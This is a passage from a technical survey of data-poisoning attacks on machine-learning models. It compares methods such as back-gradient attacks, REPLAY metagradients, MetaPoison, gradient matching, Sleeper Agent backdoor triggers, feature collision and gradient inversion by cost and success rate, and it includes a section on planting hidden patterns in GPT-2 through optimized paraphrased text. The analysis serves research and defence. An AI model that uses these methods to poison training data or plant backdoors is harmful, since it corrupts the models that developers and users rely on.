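Another remedy is to reconstruct the earlier states from the final one. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, showed how to do this for training with momentum. If $v$ is the velocity and $\gamma$ the fraction of it that survives each step, training computes

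$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\,g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta v_{t+1}$$

where $g_t$ is the training gradient at $w_t$. To reverse the step, subtract $\eta v_{t+1}$ from $w_{t+1}$ to recover $w_t$, compute $g_t$ there, and solve the first equation for $v_t$.

The last operation divides by $\gamma$, which magnifies rounding errors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hundred reversed steps multiply an error by nearly 38,000, and a thousand multiply it by about $10^{46}$. Maclaurin and colleagues traced this to the way optimization discards information about its starting point. Many starting points lead to much the same result, so the original one cannot be recovered from the result alone.

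Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by storing the information that each step discards. They represented parameters and velocities as integers, so that multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves a remainder, and packed the remainders into a buffer. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the buffer takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, roughly 200 times less than storing the parameters at every step. The ResNet-18 run would need about 17 GB. They preferred this method to checkpointing, which they thought would take too much memory for large networks trained over thousands of batches.

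They developed the method to tune settings such as learning rates, but also applied it to training data. Starting from ten blank training images, one for each digit, they adjusted the pixels to lower the loss on 10,000 MNIST validation images. A poisoner would use the same derivative to adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

### The back-gradient attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues brought this idea to poisoning in 2017. Their back-gradient attack trains the surrogate with plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps $T$, then steps backwards using

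$$w_{t-1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\; w_t)$$

This reversal is only approximate. The original step used the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, which the attacker no longer has, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient at $w_t$. In the one-parameter example, the true values going backwards from 0.650 are 0.624, 0.560, 0.400 and 0, but the algorithm reconstructs them as 0.639, 0.623, 0.597 and 0.555. As a result, the computed derivative after four steps is −0.371 instead of −0.345. A lower learning rate would reduce the error because the gradient would change less between steps.

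The experiments were small. For spam and malware detection, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 100 training examples and 400 for validation, and added up to 20 poisoned points. They unrolled 200 training steps for a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, another linear classifier. On the spam data, poisoned points making up 15% of the whole training set raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the neural network's to 25%.

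One attack on MNIST targeted a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images and used 60 unrolled steps. Adding 60 poisoned images, a budget of 6%, nearly doubled the error rate. Switching labels at random did much less damage.

They also tried the attack on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, again with 1,000 training images. The attack optimized ten poisoned images one at a time, in two passes. The network's error rate rose only slightly, whereas under the same conditions ten poisoned images raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The experiment showed that an attacker could compute a metagradient through every layer of a deep network, but it did not produce a working attack on one. Ten images were also only 1% of the training set, a very small share for an indiscriminate attack. Other researchers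 later timed the method on the full MNIST dataset.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) continues the approach in a simpler setting, attacking models that predict a number instead of a class. In each round, the attack restarts the model, trains it for $T$ steps, and uses reverse differentiation to update both the inputs and the labels of the poisoned points.

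### Truncating the backward sweep

A third remedy is to train the surrogate fully but run the backward sweep through only the last $K$ steps. The attacker then stores only $K$ states but ignores the poison's influence on earlier steps. In the one-parameter example, sweeping back through the last two of the four steps gives a metagradient of 0.108 instead of 0.121, and sweeping through the last step alone gives 0.079.

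Truncation works well there because influence fades quickly, with each step back multiplying it by 0.4. Shaban and colleagues proved that the error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The rate depends on the flattest direction. If the learning rate times the curvature in that direction is 0.001, each step back multiplies influence by 0.999, and the last 100 steps of a long run capture only about 10% of the total. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, influence grows with each step back, and the discarded steps may matter most.

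Shaban and colleagues measured how differentiating through only the last training steps affects accuracy on tasks that use metagradients to improve a model. In one task, they trained a linear classifier on 5,000 MNIST images, half of them mislabelled, by learning how much weight to give each image. Test accuracy was 88.33% when they differentiated through all 100 training steps, 88.05% for the last five steps and 87.50% for the last one. The five-step version ran about twice as fast as the full one. In another task, recognising handwritten characters from one example each, differentiating through the last ten of 50 steps gave 96.3% accuracy and took 0.7 seconds per update, compared with 95.8% and 2.2 seconds for all 50.

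These results suggest that a rough metagradient is often good enough, but they may not carry over to poisoning deep networks. In the handwriting experiment, the error shrank exponentially only when the training loss included a penalty that kept parameters near fixed values. Shaban and colleagues also proved that even a one-step sweep can lead to an exact stationary point of the outer problem, but their proof assumes at least as many adjustable inputs as model parameters. A thousand poisoned CIFAR-10 images have about three million pixel values, fewer than a third of the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. The mislabelled-data experiment did not meet this condition either, with 5,000 image weights and 7,850 parameters, and its truncated sweeps settled at points where the true metagradient was not zero.

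*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) reports that truncation causes significant bias in large problems when memory allows only a few steps. It proposes forward gradients, which track the effect of random input changes forward through training. The estimate is correct on average and needs no saved states, but it is noisy. A few random directions give a poor estimate of the gradient for any one of three million pixels.

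### Saving a few states and replaying the rest

Engstrom and colleagues returned to checkpointing and applied it recursively. Their algorithm, REPLAY, splits training into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, then splits the last segment in the same way, and so on. With 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, the first run saves every hundredth state, from 0 to 900. REPLAY then reruns training from state 900, saving every tenth state, and again from state 990, saving every state. It differentiates through those last ten steps, deletes their saved states, and moves back to state 980. It holds at most about 30 states at once.

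In general, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and computes the equivalent of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. The result is exact if every rerun reproduces the original run, so the attacker has to fix the order of the data, the random image augmentations, and any other source of randomness.

For the 78,200-step illustration, $k = 2$ requires storing about 33 states and computation equal to 17.3 training runs, while $k = 10$ requires 49 states and 5.9 runs. Using $k = 10$ therefore takes only 1.4 GB more memory and about a third of the computation. The following table compares the remedies for that run. Its training-run counts exclude the computation for differentiating each step, and its memory figures exclude the memory used during differentiation.

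| Method | Stored | Memory | Training runs | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 78,200 states | 7 TB | 1 | Yes |
| Save every 280th state | About 560 states | 50 GB | 2 | Yes |
| REPLAY, $k = 10$ | 49 states | 4.4 GB | 5.9 | Yes |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 33 states | 3 GB | 17.3 | Yes |
| Run backwards, storing lost bits | One state and the buffer | 17 GB | 2 | Yes |
| Last 100 steps only | 100 states | 9 GB | 1 | No |

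Running training backwards has practical disadvantages that the table does not show. According to Engstrom and colleagues, it needs a number format that large-scale training software does not support, and gradient descent without momentum cannot be reversed. REPLAY works with any training procedure whose steps are differentiable.

Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to two billion parameters, but they did not compute gradients through full training runs of that size. When selecting data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they applied the data weights at step 2,800 of 3,125, so the backward sweep covered only the last 325 steps. For the language model Gemma-2B, they applied the weights 150 steps from the end. Poisoned images affect training from the first epoch onwards, so the backward sweep for their poisoning attack had to cover the whole run.

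### Why exact gradients can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. Maclaurin and colleagues had already found that, with high learning rates, the gradient gave no useful information about how the final loss would respond to a moderate change, even for a small network trained for 50 steps. So they started with low learning rates and stopped once the metagradient began to grow.

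This can happen because each backward step of the recursion multiplies $a$ by $I - \eta H_t$. The vector grows in directions where the loss curves downwards, or curves upwards so steeply that the step overshoots. Growth of 5% per step over 2,880 steps would multiply it by about $10^{61}$, far beyond the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold. The parameters can stay within bounds even as the vector grows, because the curvature changes as they move. Adam, a popular optimizer, can also produce infinities, because it divides each step by the square root of an average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added a small constant inside the root.

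Even a finite metagradient helps only if it still points uphill after the poison has moved a useful distance. To measure this, Engstrom and colleagues defined empirical metasmoothness. They choose a random direction for changing the training images and train three models, on the original images, on images moved by a small amount $h$, and on images moved by $2h$. Writing the resulting parameters as $w^{(0)}$, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$, the score is

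$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(w^{(1)}_i - w^{(0)}_i\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(w^{(2)}_i - w^{(1)}_i\big)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \big|w^{(2)}_i - w^{(0)}_i\big|$$

A score of 1 means that every parameter that moved kept moving in the same direction when the change to the data doubled. Parameters that reversed direction lower the score. The measurement does not use metagradients, so errors in computing them cannot distort it.

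Engstrom and colleagues then tried a fixed list of changes to a ResNet-9, a small image network, and kept the combination that scored well. Wider layers helped, as did scaling down the network's final outputs and placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using batch averages, before the activation function instead of after it. For the poisoning surrogate, they also replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. A tiny change in an image can switch which value max pooling selects, whereas an average changes gradually.

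These modifications reduced accuracy only slightly, and the most metasmooth procedures were nearly as accurate as the best one in the search. Metasmoothness also strongly predicted how much gradient ascent on the training images could raise a model's validation loss.

### The poisoning results

The attack started with 1,000 unaltered images from the 40,000 used for training. Another 10,000 images were used for validation and 10,000 for testing. At each step, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from random parameters on freshly shuffled data and computed the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images. They moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of its metagradient's sign, then clipped the result to the valid range. Because the starting parameters and data order changed each time, the poison could not depend on one particular run. The attack also optimized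 the labels, which could be mixtures of several classes, so it was not a clean-label attack.

Under the metasmooth procedure, accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that Engstrom and colleagues cite for a single-layer network trained on clean data. Researchers had previously struggled to build attacks on deep networks that lowered accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data poisoned. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Canceling, had almost no effect in the retest, which restricted its poison to valid pixel values.

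The attack did about a quarter less damage when the victim used a standard training procedure, with accuracy falling from 92.8% to 82.6%. That loss of 10.2 points is still about four times the budget of 2.5%. The standard victim used the same type of network and the same clean data as the surrogate, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would affect a victim with a very different architecture.

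The length of the unrolled run is uncertain because the paper's main text describes 12 epochs of training, while its list of settings for the poisoning experiments gives 18 epochs with batches of 250. On 40,000 images that makes 1,920 or 2,880 steps, a small fraction of the 78,200 in the ResNet-18 illustration. At 90 MB each, even 2,880 states would take 260 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The attack was therefore practical largely because the network was small and trained quickly. The paper reports neither the hardware nor the running time of the poisoning experiments, so GPU-hours cannot be calculated.

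### The cost of differentiating a backward pass

Besides replaying the training steps, the attacker must differentiate each step's backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself.

A common rule of thumb, that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, gives a rough estimate for the poisoning run. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a training step takes three and differentiating that step takes four to six, so the backward sweep takes as much computation as 1.3 to 2 training runs. With 2,880 steps and $k = 10$, REPLAY adds about 4.5 runs. One metagradient takes roughly as much computation as six training runs, and a hundred updates of the poison take as much as about 600.

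These counts understate actual running times. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation requires 32-bit or similar arithmetic, whereas much ordinary training runs faster at lower precision. There was also no equivalent of FlashAttention, an optimized routine that speeds up language models, for differentiating a backward pass. Differentiating even a single step can require more memory than a processor has. For CLIP, with 4,096 examples in a batch, Engstrom and colleagues had to recompute intermediate values within each step and process the batch in pieces. The updates to the poison must also run one after another, because each metagradient depends on the poison produced by the previous update.

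### Metagradients for text

An attacker cannot follow a metagradient directly through text because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) instead took the metagradient with respect to the weight of each training text, which estimates how much increasing that weight would help reach a chosen goal. They then used these values as rewards to train a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles in ways that better served the goal.

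One experiment planted a QR code in the parameters of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each round trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on 98,304 paraphrases and differentiated through all 96 steps. After 200 rounds, training on the paraphrases changed a 21-by-21 block of parameters so that the signs of the changes formed a scannable code. A smaller version planted the number 67 using paraphrases that still looked like normal rewrites of Wikipedia.

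The smaller version also tested how much of the training run the metagradient needs to cover. Only metagradients through 96 steps of Adam reproduced the pattern perfectly. Those through eight steps or one did less well, although the number of steps was only weakly related to the result. Metagradients through plain gradient descent failed at every length. With one such step, the metagradient reduces to comparing the gradient of a training text with the gradient of the goal, a common approximation to influence functions. The failure suggests that the optimizer's behaviour matters for this kind of precise control.

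Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the technique for subtle data poisoning, but their setting was much easier than that of an ordinary attack because GPT-2 started from known parameters and trained only on the optimized text, with no clean data to dilute it. *GUILD* (2026), which uses REPLAY to work out how individual demonstrations affect a trained robot, also says that saving only a few states makes exact metagradients practical. But when Thrush and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the larger Llama 3.2, they still had enough compute to differentiate through only one training step.

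## Looking a few steps ahead, or at one fixed model

Two attacks from 2020 avoid differentiating through a whole training run. MetaPoison differentiates through only two training steps, starting from surrogates at many different stages of training. Gradient matching uses one trained surrogate, whose parameters stay fixed while the attacker adjusts the poison. Both are targeted, clean-label attacks on image classifiers and can work against a victim trained from random parameters. They alter existing images, so their budgets are measured as the share of the training set they alter.

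### Two steps from many starting points

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) try to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image, such as labelling a particular bird as a dog. Let $L_{adv}(w)$ be the loss on that image, computed with the attacker's chosen wrong label, for a model with parameters $w$. Starting from a partly trained surrogate, the attack takes two training steps on the clean and poisoned data together to reach parameters $w_2$. It then differentiates $L_{adv}(w_2)$ back through both steps to the poisoned pixels and changes them to lower the loss. Each pixel may change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, apart from a slight shift in the image's colours.

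Two steps are far short of full training, and they show only whether the poison nudges the surrogate towards the wrong answer from its current state. In one experiment, the attacker's loss after two steps fell from about 9 to about 4, but the surrogate would misclassify the image only if the loss fell below zero. Victims still misclassified the image after full training, because the nudges added up over thousands of steps. The loss levelled off after about 25 updates of the poison, but the poison kept becoming more effective for up to 200. An attacker therefore can't tell from the surrogates alone how well the poison will work.

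Huang and colleagues found that poison made on a single surrogate network overfits to that network's parameters at that epoch and fails on a new network with a different random initialization. They therefore used 24 surrogates at staggered stages of training and averaged the attacker's loss across them. After each update of the poison, every surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reaches the last epoch in the range restarts from new random parameters. The poison therefore has to work at every stage of training and from many initializations.

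Their experiments support this design. Poison from one surrogate was ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Restarting surrogates from new random parameters raised success from 51% to 60%. Unrolling one step gave worse poison than unrolling two, but two to nine steps worked about equally well. Huang and colleagues also cite a truncation proof for strongly convex losses, but for a deep network, this comparison is better evidence for the short look-ahead.

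With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. With 0.5% altered, it also worked more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training procedure. An indiscriminate version, which other researchers have since timed, raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

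### Counting MetaPoison's epochs

Huang and colleagues report that 60 updates of 500 poisoned images took about six GPU-hours. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, converted the work into equivalent training epochs:

$$(2 + 1) \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$$

The first bracket contains the two unrolled steps and the clean epoch that each surrogate trains for between updates. An unrolled step counts as a whole epoch because it uses both the clean data and the poisoned images. The factor of 2 accounts for differentiating through the steps, 60 is the number of updates, and 24 is the number of surrogates.

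Pretraining the surrogates to their staggered stages adds 0 + 1 + … + 23 epochs. Geiping and colleagues give this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but 253 is the sum up to 22. The correct figures are 276 and 8,916. The formula also doubles the clean epoch, although the attack doesn't differentiate through it. Counting that epoch once reduces the total without pretraining from 8,640 to 7,200. These corrections matter little compared with the uncertainty in the factor of 2, since differentiating a training step takes somewhat more computation than the step itself.

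If the total is about right, six GPU-hours works out to only 2.4 seconds per epoch. That is possible because the default network had six layers and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. The same number of epochs would take far longer on a larger network or dataset.

By the earlier estimate, an exact metagradient through an 18-epoch run takes as much computation as about six such runs, or 108 epochs, so 60 updates would take about 6,500 epochs. MetaPoison looks only two steps ahead, but its surrogates add enough computation to bring its total above that. It saves computation when training is long. Huang and colleagues trained their victims for 200 epochs, and 60 exact metagradients through a run of that length would take roughly 90,000 epochs.

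Saving and reusing surrogates reduces the total computing time slightly. The surrogates train only on clean data between updates, so their parameters do not depend on the poison, and an attacker can reuse the saved copies for another target. Huang and colleagues cut the time from six GPU-hours to five by loading saved surrogates. Most of the computation is still needed because every change to the poison requires new unrolled steps.

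Training the surrogates in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the GPU-hours. The 24 surrogates within one update do not depend on each other, but the 60 updates still have to run in order. In principle, 24 processors could finish six hours of single-processor work in about 15 minutes.

### Matching gradients at one fixed model

Gradient matching starts from a simple observation. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, training would fit it and the attack would succeed. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter correctly labelled images so that they push the parameters in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues take a surrogate already trained on clean data, keep its parameters $w$ fixed, and compute two gradients:

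$$g_{adv} = \nabla_w L_{adv}(w), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i} \nabla_w L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

The first comes from the target image with the wrong label. The second is the sum of the training gradients of the poisoned images, where $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is its correct label. The attacker chooses the changes to minimize

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{adv},\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_{adv}\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

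The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the objective is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. It does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training. Matching lengths as well lowered the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 from 91% to 61%, although it worked better on very narrow networks.

Gradient matching is closely related to unrolling a single training step. After one step from $w$, the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the poison is approximately $-\eta\,g_{adv}^{\top}B$, where $B$ is again the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the poisoned pixels. Raising the inner product of $g_{adv}$ and $g_p$ therefore moves the poison in approximately the same direction as lowering that loss. Gradient matching leaves out the Hessian and everything after the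 first step.

Each update needs only the poisoned images. With $w$ fixed, the target gradient does not change, so the attacker computes it once. The clean images do not affect the objective, whereas in MetaPoison they help determine the weights that the unrolled steps reach. The attacker still has to differentiate through a backward pass, but only for the small poisoned subset, and doesn't need to know the rest of the training set exactly.

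Geiping and colleagues took 250 steps from each of eight random starting perturbations and kept the set with the lowest objective. Each poisoned image is therefore processed 2,000 times, which amounts to 20 epochs for a 1% budget and two for a 0.1% budget, whatever the size of the dataset. The extra differentiation makes the actual computation a few times higher. Training the CIFAR-10 surrogate takes another 40 epochs, whereas anyone can download a trained ImageNet model.

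Restarts multiply the crafting computation by eight but need no new surrogate. Using data augmentation during crafting adds even less computation. Victims usually crop, shift and flip their training images at random, which can destroy a carefully tuned perturbation. The attack applies similar random changes at every step and differentiates through them, so the poison also works on altered images. When the victim used augmentation, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5% if the attack had not included these changes, but was 91.25% if it had. Geiping and colleagues concluded that augmentation could replace an ensemble of eight surrogates, which would require eight times the pretraining.

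### Success rates and timings

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values in 1% of images changed by up to 16, gradient matching made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target in 90% of trials. MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of trials in the same comparison. Both figures come from ten randomly chosen targets, each tested on eight victim models. Success depends heavily on how much the pixel values may change. On a separate benchmark with a limit of 8, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against a ResNet-18.

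The ImageNet results were more striking because the budgets were smaller. Altering 0.05% of the images, by no more than 8 per pixel value, worked in eight of ten trials on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with one victim trained on each poisoned dataset. The attack transferred less well to Cloud AutoML, even with a limit of 32. Only one of five models ranked the wrong label first, though all five ranked it in their top five.

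Geiping and colleagues produced the ImageNet poison in under four GPU-hours and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days, about 3,000 times as long. However, they calculated the MetaPoison figure from the epoch count rather than measuring it. The four hours also exclude the training of the surrogate, which they downloaded. Excluding it is reasonable if an attacker can download a suitable model, but it understates the compute needed for an unusual dataset or architecture.

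### When alignment at one point is not enough

The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's model passes through thousands during training. The one-parameter model $y = wx$ shows the difficulty. Training on the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives $w = 1$. If the attacker wants the model to predict 0 at $x = 1$, the adversarial loss is $L_{adv} = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, with gradient $w$. The attacker adds a poisoned point at (1.5, 1), whose training gradient is $1.5(1.5w - 1)$.

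At $w = 1$ the two gradients are 1 and 0.75. They point the same way, so the matching objective is 0, its best possible value. At $w = 0.5$ they are 0.5 and −0.375, which point in opposite directions. If the victim starts at $w = 0$, the poison pushes it the wrong way until $w$ passes 0.667. The clean data also limit the final effect. Setting the complete training gradient to zero,

$$5(w - 1) + 1.5(1.5w - 1) = 0$$

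gives $w = 0.897$. The attack moves the prediction from 1 to 0.897, far short of 0, despite perfect alignment at the surrogate's parameters.

Geiping and colleagues prove a proposition about when ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. Suppose the gradient of $L_{adv}$ changes by at most $M$ times the distance the parameters move, and let $\varphi_t$ be the angle between the attacker's gradient and the complete training gradient at step $t$. The attacker's loss falls at that step if, for some fixed $\beta < 1$,

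$$\eta_t M < \beta \cos\varphi_t\, \frac{\|\nabla L_{adv}(w_t)\|}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}$$

The main text of *Witches' Brew* inverts this ratio, but the form given here follows its proof. The condition requires a positive cosine and a small enough learning rate. For example, if the gradients are equally long and the cosine is 0.1, the learning rate must be less than $0.1/M$. The training gradient in this condition includes the clean data, whereas the attack aligns only the gradient of the poisoned images.

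Under the proposition, the gradient of the attacker's loss also tends to zero if the cosine stays above some positive value from a certain step onwards. This fails for ordinary training in the toy model. A victim that starts at $w = 1$ and takes small steps has perfectly aligned gradients throughout, yet it stops at $w = 0.897$, where the attacker's gradient is still 0.897. The proof avoids this by making each step about as large as the condition allows, which would require the learning rate to grow without limit as the training gradient vanished. Even a zero gradient would not guarantee that the target is misclassified.

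The case for gradient matching therefore rests on experiments. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine throughout training of a ResNet-18. Its average over each epoch stayed positive on poisoned data but became negative after an early phase on clean data, where normal training moved the model away from the attacker's goal. Alignment created at one set of parameters can thus persist at others, although these averages do not show that the condition held at every step, and many batches contain one poisoned image or none.

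### Paying for more surrogates

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found that keeping the surrogate fixed makes the attack substantially less effective. They adapted gradient matching to backdoors by replacing the single target with many images from one class, each carrying a small coloured patch as the trigger. The training images never contain the patch. A surrogate trained on clean data may respond differently from a victim trained on poisoned data, so they retrained the surrogate several times while making the poison, each time on the current version of the poisoned data.

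The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of images altered. The third column counts each retraining as one full run.

| Surrogates | Retrainings of each | Surrogate training runs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 63.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 64.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 74.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 85.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 88.5% |

Retraining one surrogate four times was a better use of computation than training four surrogates once. Increasing the number of runs from five to 20 raised the success rate by only about three percentage points, which is within measurement uncertainty. On ImageNet, two retrainings doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%. But an attacker can't download a surrogate trained on the latest poison, so retraining removes much of the reason gradient matching took little computation on ImageNet.

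Ensembles are more useful when the victim's architecture is unknown. Poison made on a ResNet-18 with retraining succeeded only about 30% of the time against two other architectures. An ensemble of six surrogates, covering all three architectures and without retraining, raised the average success rate to 73%. When Souri and colleagues left the victim's architecture out of the ensemble, the average was 54%.

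### Feature collision

An older method uses a fixed network in a simpler way and needs no second derivatives. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, alter a correctly labelled image until the network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target. If $f(x)$ is the list of values in the layer before the final classification, $x_{target}$ is the target and $b$ is the original image, the attacker solves

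$$\min_x\; \|f(x) - f(x_{target})\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term brings the two representations together. The second, weighted by a $\beta$ unrelated to the one above, keeps the poisoned image looking like the original. Each step takes one ordinary forward and backward pass on one image.

This attack works extremely well when the victim retrains only the network's last layer. On the dog and fish images that Koh and Liang had used, one poisoned image per target was enough to succeed on all 1,099 targets, compared with 57% for the influence-function attack. Making each poisoned image took up to 1,000 steps, which required fewer image passes than one epoch on the 1,801 training images. The task favoured the attacker because the last layer had more weights than there were training examples, so training was certain to fit the poisoned image.

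When the victim adjusts every layer, it learns to tell the poisoned image and the target apart again. Shafahi and colleagues found that the early layers changed and the poisoned image moved back among images of its own class, while the target stayed where it was. They overcame this about 60% of the time by using 50 poisoned images and blending a faint copy of the target into each. Even then, the victim started from pretrained parameters and trained for only ten epochs at a very low learning rate.

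A different feature extractor causes the same kind of problem. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by making poison on several extractors together, scaling the distances so that no single network dominates. The method still depends on the victim's features resembling those of the extractors used to make the poison. Geiping and colleagues replaced gradient matching with the collision objective of Shafahi and colleagues, leaving the rest of their procedure unchanged, and the attack succeeded in 1.25% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded more often, probably largely because it includes the parameters of every layer.

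### Rebuilding the poison at every step

Gradient matching weakens as the attacker adds targets, because the gradient from one set of poisoned images has to match several unrelated gradients. With the CIFAR-10 budget fixed at 1%, success per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 targets it was 18%, even at a 4% budget. An indiscriminate attack has to affect thousands of images, far more than the 16 targets in this test.

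*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reached that goal by giving the attacker much more access. The attacker knows the victim's parameters at every training step and adds new poisoned points to each batch. The attacker first chooses a harmful gradient, then searches for images and labels that produce it. Privacy researchers developed this search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private training images from shared gradients.

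One harmful choice reverses training. If poisoned points make up a share $\alpha$ of the batch and the clean points have average gradient $g$, the poisoned points need an average gradient of

$$g_p = -\,\frac{1 - \alpha + \lambda}{\alpha}\; g$$

to turn the batch average into $-\lambda g$, which makes the victim climb the loss instead of descending it. At $\alpha$ = 1%, this gradient must be more than 99 times as long as $g$. Length matters here, unlike in the cosine objective. The attacker does not see the clean batch and has to estimate $g$ from similar data.

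There may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues confirmed that data poisoning was less effective overall than sending harmful gradients directly, but it could still reduce a network's accuracy to random guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

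The result does not apply to an attacker who publishes images once and waits. Rebuilding the poison at each step removes the mismatch between surrogate and victim, but the attacker needs continuous access to the victim's parameters, as a participant in shared training might have. The attacker must also run a new optimization for every batch. In the earlier 78,200-step example, that would mean 78,200 optimizations, each completed before the next training step.

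### Choosing a harmful model first

Fine-tuning suits gradient matching better because an attacker may know the victim's starting parameters. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action so that a robot or other agent can plan. The victim fine-tunes a pretrained world model on 5,000 recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. The attacker can alter the resulting state in 10% of the transitions.

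The attack, called SWAAP, has two stages. The first searches for a world model that leads to bad plans but still predicts fairly accurately. This search is itself a bilevel problem, because the agent adapts its plans to the model. SWAAP solves it with BOME, the Hessian-free method that Liao and colleagues tested on classifiers. The second stage uses gradient matching to choose altered states whose training gradient points from the original model towards the harmful one.

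The second stage is computationally easier than poisoning images because the attacker changes the value the model should predict rather than its input. With a squared-error loss, the training gradient is linear in that value, so differentiating the gradient with respect to it requires only first derivatives of the network.

On one RTX 5080 graphics card, the first stage, choosing the harmful model, took about one hour for two groups of simulated tasks and two hours for a third. The second stage took about ten minutes, bringing the total to roughly 1.2 to 2.2 GPU-hours. These times are not comparable with those for image classifiers, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and the victim's starting parameters are known.

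SWAAP lowered the average score of a simulated running dog from 637 to 478, but lowered a walking humanoid's only from 868 to 775. Replacing the victim's model directly with the harmful one lowered the scores to 270 and 307, so the poisoned data achieved only part of the intended change. On one robotic pushing task, data aimed at a randomly perturbed model did more damage than SWAAP. Hu and colleagues used settings that favoured stealth, and looser settings often did more damage. They also note that the first stage selects a harmful model without accounting for how easily poisoned data can produce it. The same question arises for Gradient Canceling, the indiscriminate attack on classifiers that starts from a chosen set of parameters.

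## Building poisoned data for a chosen set of parameters

Gradient Canceling splits the bilevel problem into two stages. The attacker first finds parameters at which the model performs badly, then builds poisoned points that make the training gradient zero there, so that a retrained model can settle at those parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) introduced the attack, which is indiscriminate and adds points to an intact training set. The second stage requires no retraining, which saves a great deal of computation. However, no poison within the budget can reach some parameters, and the attack's best results relied on images with impossible pixel values.

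### Damaging the model directly

Finding bad parameters is easy for someone who can edit the model. Gradient-based parameter corruption, a method from 2020, starts from a trained model and moves its parameters in the direction that raises the loss, up to a limit set as a fraction of their original size. A data poisoner, who can't edit the victim's model, can apply this method to a private copy and use the resulting parameters as a target.

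The method lowers accuracy a lot relative to how far it moves the parameters. On an MNIST convolutional network with 99.13% accuracy, moving the parameters by half their size lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA, the earlier attack by the same researchers, moved the parameters of the same type of network by 74% of their size with a 3% budget, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points.

To choose a target, Lu and colleagues prepare several corrupted models with changes of different sizes. They discard those that need too large a budget, run the second stage on the rest, and keep the one that does the most damage on validation data. Each candidate they test this way adds a full run of the second stage to the computation.

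### Canceling the clean gradient

Let $\hat w$ be the target parameters. At $\hat w$, let $g_{tr}$ be the average training gradient of the clean points and $g_p$ that of the poisoned points. The attack solves

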